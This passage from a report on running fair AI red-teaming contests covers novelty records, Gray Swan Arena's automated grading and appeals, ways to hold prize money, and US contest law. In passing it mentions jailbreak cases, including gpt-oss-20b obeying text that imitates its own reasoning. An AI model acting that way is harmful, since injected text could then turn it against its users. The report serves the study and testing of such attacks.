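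5. If the host produces no matching record, the flaw counts as new. Flaws that its staff find after the launch don't count against contestants.

The host can open the record privately to the judge if the flaw would be dangerous to publish. The host should also list any public sources that count as prior knowledge, because a contestant can check those without help.

A dishonest host could fill its tree with thousands of attacks written by a language model and hope that one resembles a winning entry. Publishing the number of records makes this easy to notice, and the rules can limit that number. The rules can also require every record to include a working attack, and the outside judge can test a random sample of them.

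The commitment proves when the host wrote a record, but the judge must still decide how similar two flaws are. For example, if OpenAI had already recorded that gpt-oss-20b obeys text that imitates its own reasoning, the judge would have to decide whether the lucky-coin trick was a duplicate or a new flaw. With ordinary software, the judge can ask whether one repair would fix both flaws. That test works badly for a language model, because developers often deal with flaws by retraining the model, which may affect many behaviours at once. The gpt-oss rules allowed part marks for variations, which handled this problem better than an all-or-nothing prize would have.

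Some companies may not want a long list of known flaws, because it could be used as evidence against them if one of those flaws later harms a customer. A company that can't accept this risk should drop the novelty requirement or let outsiders judge novelty from public sources alone.

### How Gray Swan's Arena handles appeals

Gray Swan's Arena platform receives far more attempts than people could judge. Gray Swan (2025) reports that in its agent challenge of spring 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models and broke them 62,000 times. Judging every attempt by hand would have taken 30,000 hours at one minute each.

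An automatic grader therefore makes the first decision. Under the rules for Gray Swan's event at the 2025 DEF CON convention, the grader compared each submission with criteria for the targeted behaviour and immediately accepted or rejected it. Contestants could appeal, and Gray Swan staff and invited security experts would review the appeals after the event and make the final decision. For the spring challenge, the rules on judging and appeals named experts from the UK and US government AI safety institutes, which is a useful check on a host that has AI companies as customers.

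Even a fairly consistent grader makes many mistakes over 1.8 million attempts. If Gray Swan's grader were as consistent as the one in Anthropic's 2025 demo, where a rerun would have changed 0.26% of outcomes, a rerun would change about 4,700 results. Gray Swan could show how well its grader works by publishing the number of appeals, the share that succeeded, and the reasons for its decisions in disputed cases. In contests with prizes for speed, an attempt that succeeds on appeal should keep its original time.

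Contests in which programmers look for flaws in financial software offer two models for appeals. On Cyfrin's platform, contestants have two days after the provisional results are released to appeal the verdicts on their own submissions. Those with a good record can also challenge verdicts on other people's submissions, which helps expose favouritism. Cantina's *Escalation Procedures* allow only the person who submitted a finding to appeal, and deduct $100 from future winnings if the appeal fails.

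The penalty discourages appeals over small prizes more than appeals over large ones. If a successful appeal is worth $250, the amount of each cash prize at the DEF CON event, and the penalty is $100, an appeal is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 29% (100/350). For a $50,000 prize, a 0.2% chance is enough. Cantina, like Gray Swan, reviews appeals itself and makes the final decision, so neither procedure protects contestants against the platform.

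A host can also avoid paying by disqualifying contestants. The Arena's 2025 rules barred automated tools and required contestants to write every attack by hand. Contestants would struggle to prove that they had not used automated tools, so a host that wanted to keep its money could invoke such a rule against almost anyone. There is no evidence that Gray Swan misused this rule. The rules should specify what evidence justifies disqualification and let somebody outside the company decide.

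Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 to focus on AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the first challenge, which released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn reports that the rules now require a person to drive each AI agent, and that Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and certificates, and the best contestants may be invited to work on testing for real customers. These opportunities appeal to contestants, but also give them a reason not to annoy Gray Swan by complaining.

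### Who holds the prize money

Fair judging does little for the winner if the host doesn't pay. The four common ways to hold prize money differ in what triggers payment and who can block it.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Host's promise | The host accepts that somebody has won | The host |
| Escrow agent | The condition in the escrow agreement, such as a correct flag or the judges' signed decision | Whoever decides whether the condition is met, or the agent |
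| Bond | The winner shows that the host owed the prize and didn't pay | The company that issued the bond, until the winner proves the claim |
| Smart contract | The program receives the required data or signature | Whoever controls the required signature, the server or any power to change the program |

Most hosts simply promise to pay. This costs nothing and works well enough when a famous company owes a small amount, but a start-up may run out of money before the contest ends.

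An escrow agent, usually a law firm or a specialised company, holds the money from the start. The agreement's wording matters more than the choice of agent, because the host can still block payment if the agreement requires its consent. The company that offers $10,000 for its chatbot's secret phrase could instead tell the agent to pay the first person who sends a phrase matching the published commitment. If the commitment has a secret salt, the agent should hold the salt too. The agreement should also set a closing date, when the money goes back to the company if nobody has won.

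With a bond, the host pays a fee to an insurer or similar company, which promises to cover the prize if the host doesn't pay. This ties up less of the host's cash than escrow and protects the winner if the host goes bankrupt. But the bond company will normally want proof that the winner earned the prize. If the host says the entry broke the rules, the winner may have to win that dispute in court before the company pays.

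A smart contract can pay a prize without anybody's permission if a program can check the win. For example, it can store the hash of a long random flag and pay whoever submits the flag. But a submission is often visible on the blockchain's network before it takes effect, so a thief can copy the flag, offer a higher fee and claim the prize first. The contract should therefore require the winner to submit a salted hash of the flag and their payment address, wait until the blockchain has recorded it, and only then reveal the flag. A thief who copies the flag at that point is too late, because the contract pays whoever submitted the earliest matching salted hash.

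A smart contract can't judge whether an answer was harmful or a proof correct. It has to accept a signed message from a judge, so whoever controls the judge's key controls the money. Freysa's contract had this weakness because it depended on a server to report the chatbot's decision. A host can reduce the risk by requiring signatures from any two of three people: one the host chooses, one the contestants choose, and an independent arbitrator. The same arrangement works without a blockchain if an ordinary escrow agent holds the money.

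### What the law requires

Two US federal statutes deal directly with fairness in contests. One of them, section 3719 of title 15 of the US Code, lets federal agencies run prize competitions. Under it, a judge may not work for a registered participant, have a personal or financial interest in one, or have a family or financial relationship with one. The agency must announce in advance how it will choose the winner, and it can't announce a prize until the money has been appropriated or someone has committed it in writing.

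These are good rules, but they bind agencies, so they don't apply to a contest a private company runs on its own website. DARPA's support for First Proof wouldn't by itself make the third batch an agency prize competition. The statute also deals mainly with ties between judges and contestants. OpenAI hosted the gpt-oss challenge and didn't compete in it, so the restriction on judges would not obviously have barred its three employees from the panel. A host that adopts these rules voluntarily should extend them to judges with a stake in the system under attack.

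The other statute came out of the quiz-show frauds of the 1950s. Producers of the television programme *Twenty-One* gave the contestant Charles Van Doren questions and answers in advance and told his opponent, Herbert Stempel, to lose. Van Doren admitted this to a congressional committee in 1959. No federal law specifically banned rigging a quiz show, and prosecutors in New York charged contestants with lying to a grand jury.

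Congress responded in 1960 with what is now section 509 of title 47. The law makes it a crime to give a contestant "special and secret assistance" that fixes the result of a broadcast contest of knowledge or skill, if the aim is to deceive the audience. The ban also covers persuading a contestant to hold back, other schemes to fix the outcome, and knowingly broadcasting or sponsoring a fixed contest. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

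The statute defines a contest as one that a radio or television station broadcasts, with a prize announced on the air. It does not cover a contest that exists only on a website or an internet stream, even if the host leaks the flag to a favoured contestant, which is much what the producers of *Twenty-One* did. If a television station broadcast a contest between AI systems for a cash prize, the law could well apply.

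Private online contests are still subject to general law. In the United States, a published offer of a prize can become a binding contract when somebody meets its terms. Courts usually respect a rule that the judges' decision is final, but they can intervene in cases of fraud or bad faith. A host that collected entry fees for a contest it had secretly fixed could face wire fraud charges, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that used a rigged contest to advertise its product. But somebody would first have to discover and prove the rigging.

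New York and Florida require companies that run promotional games of chance with more than $5,000 in prizes to secure the prize money with a trust account or bond. These laws generally don't cover contests of skill, so a company can offer $10,000 for breaking its chatbot without setting any money aside.
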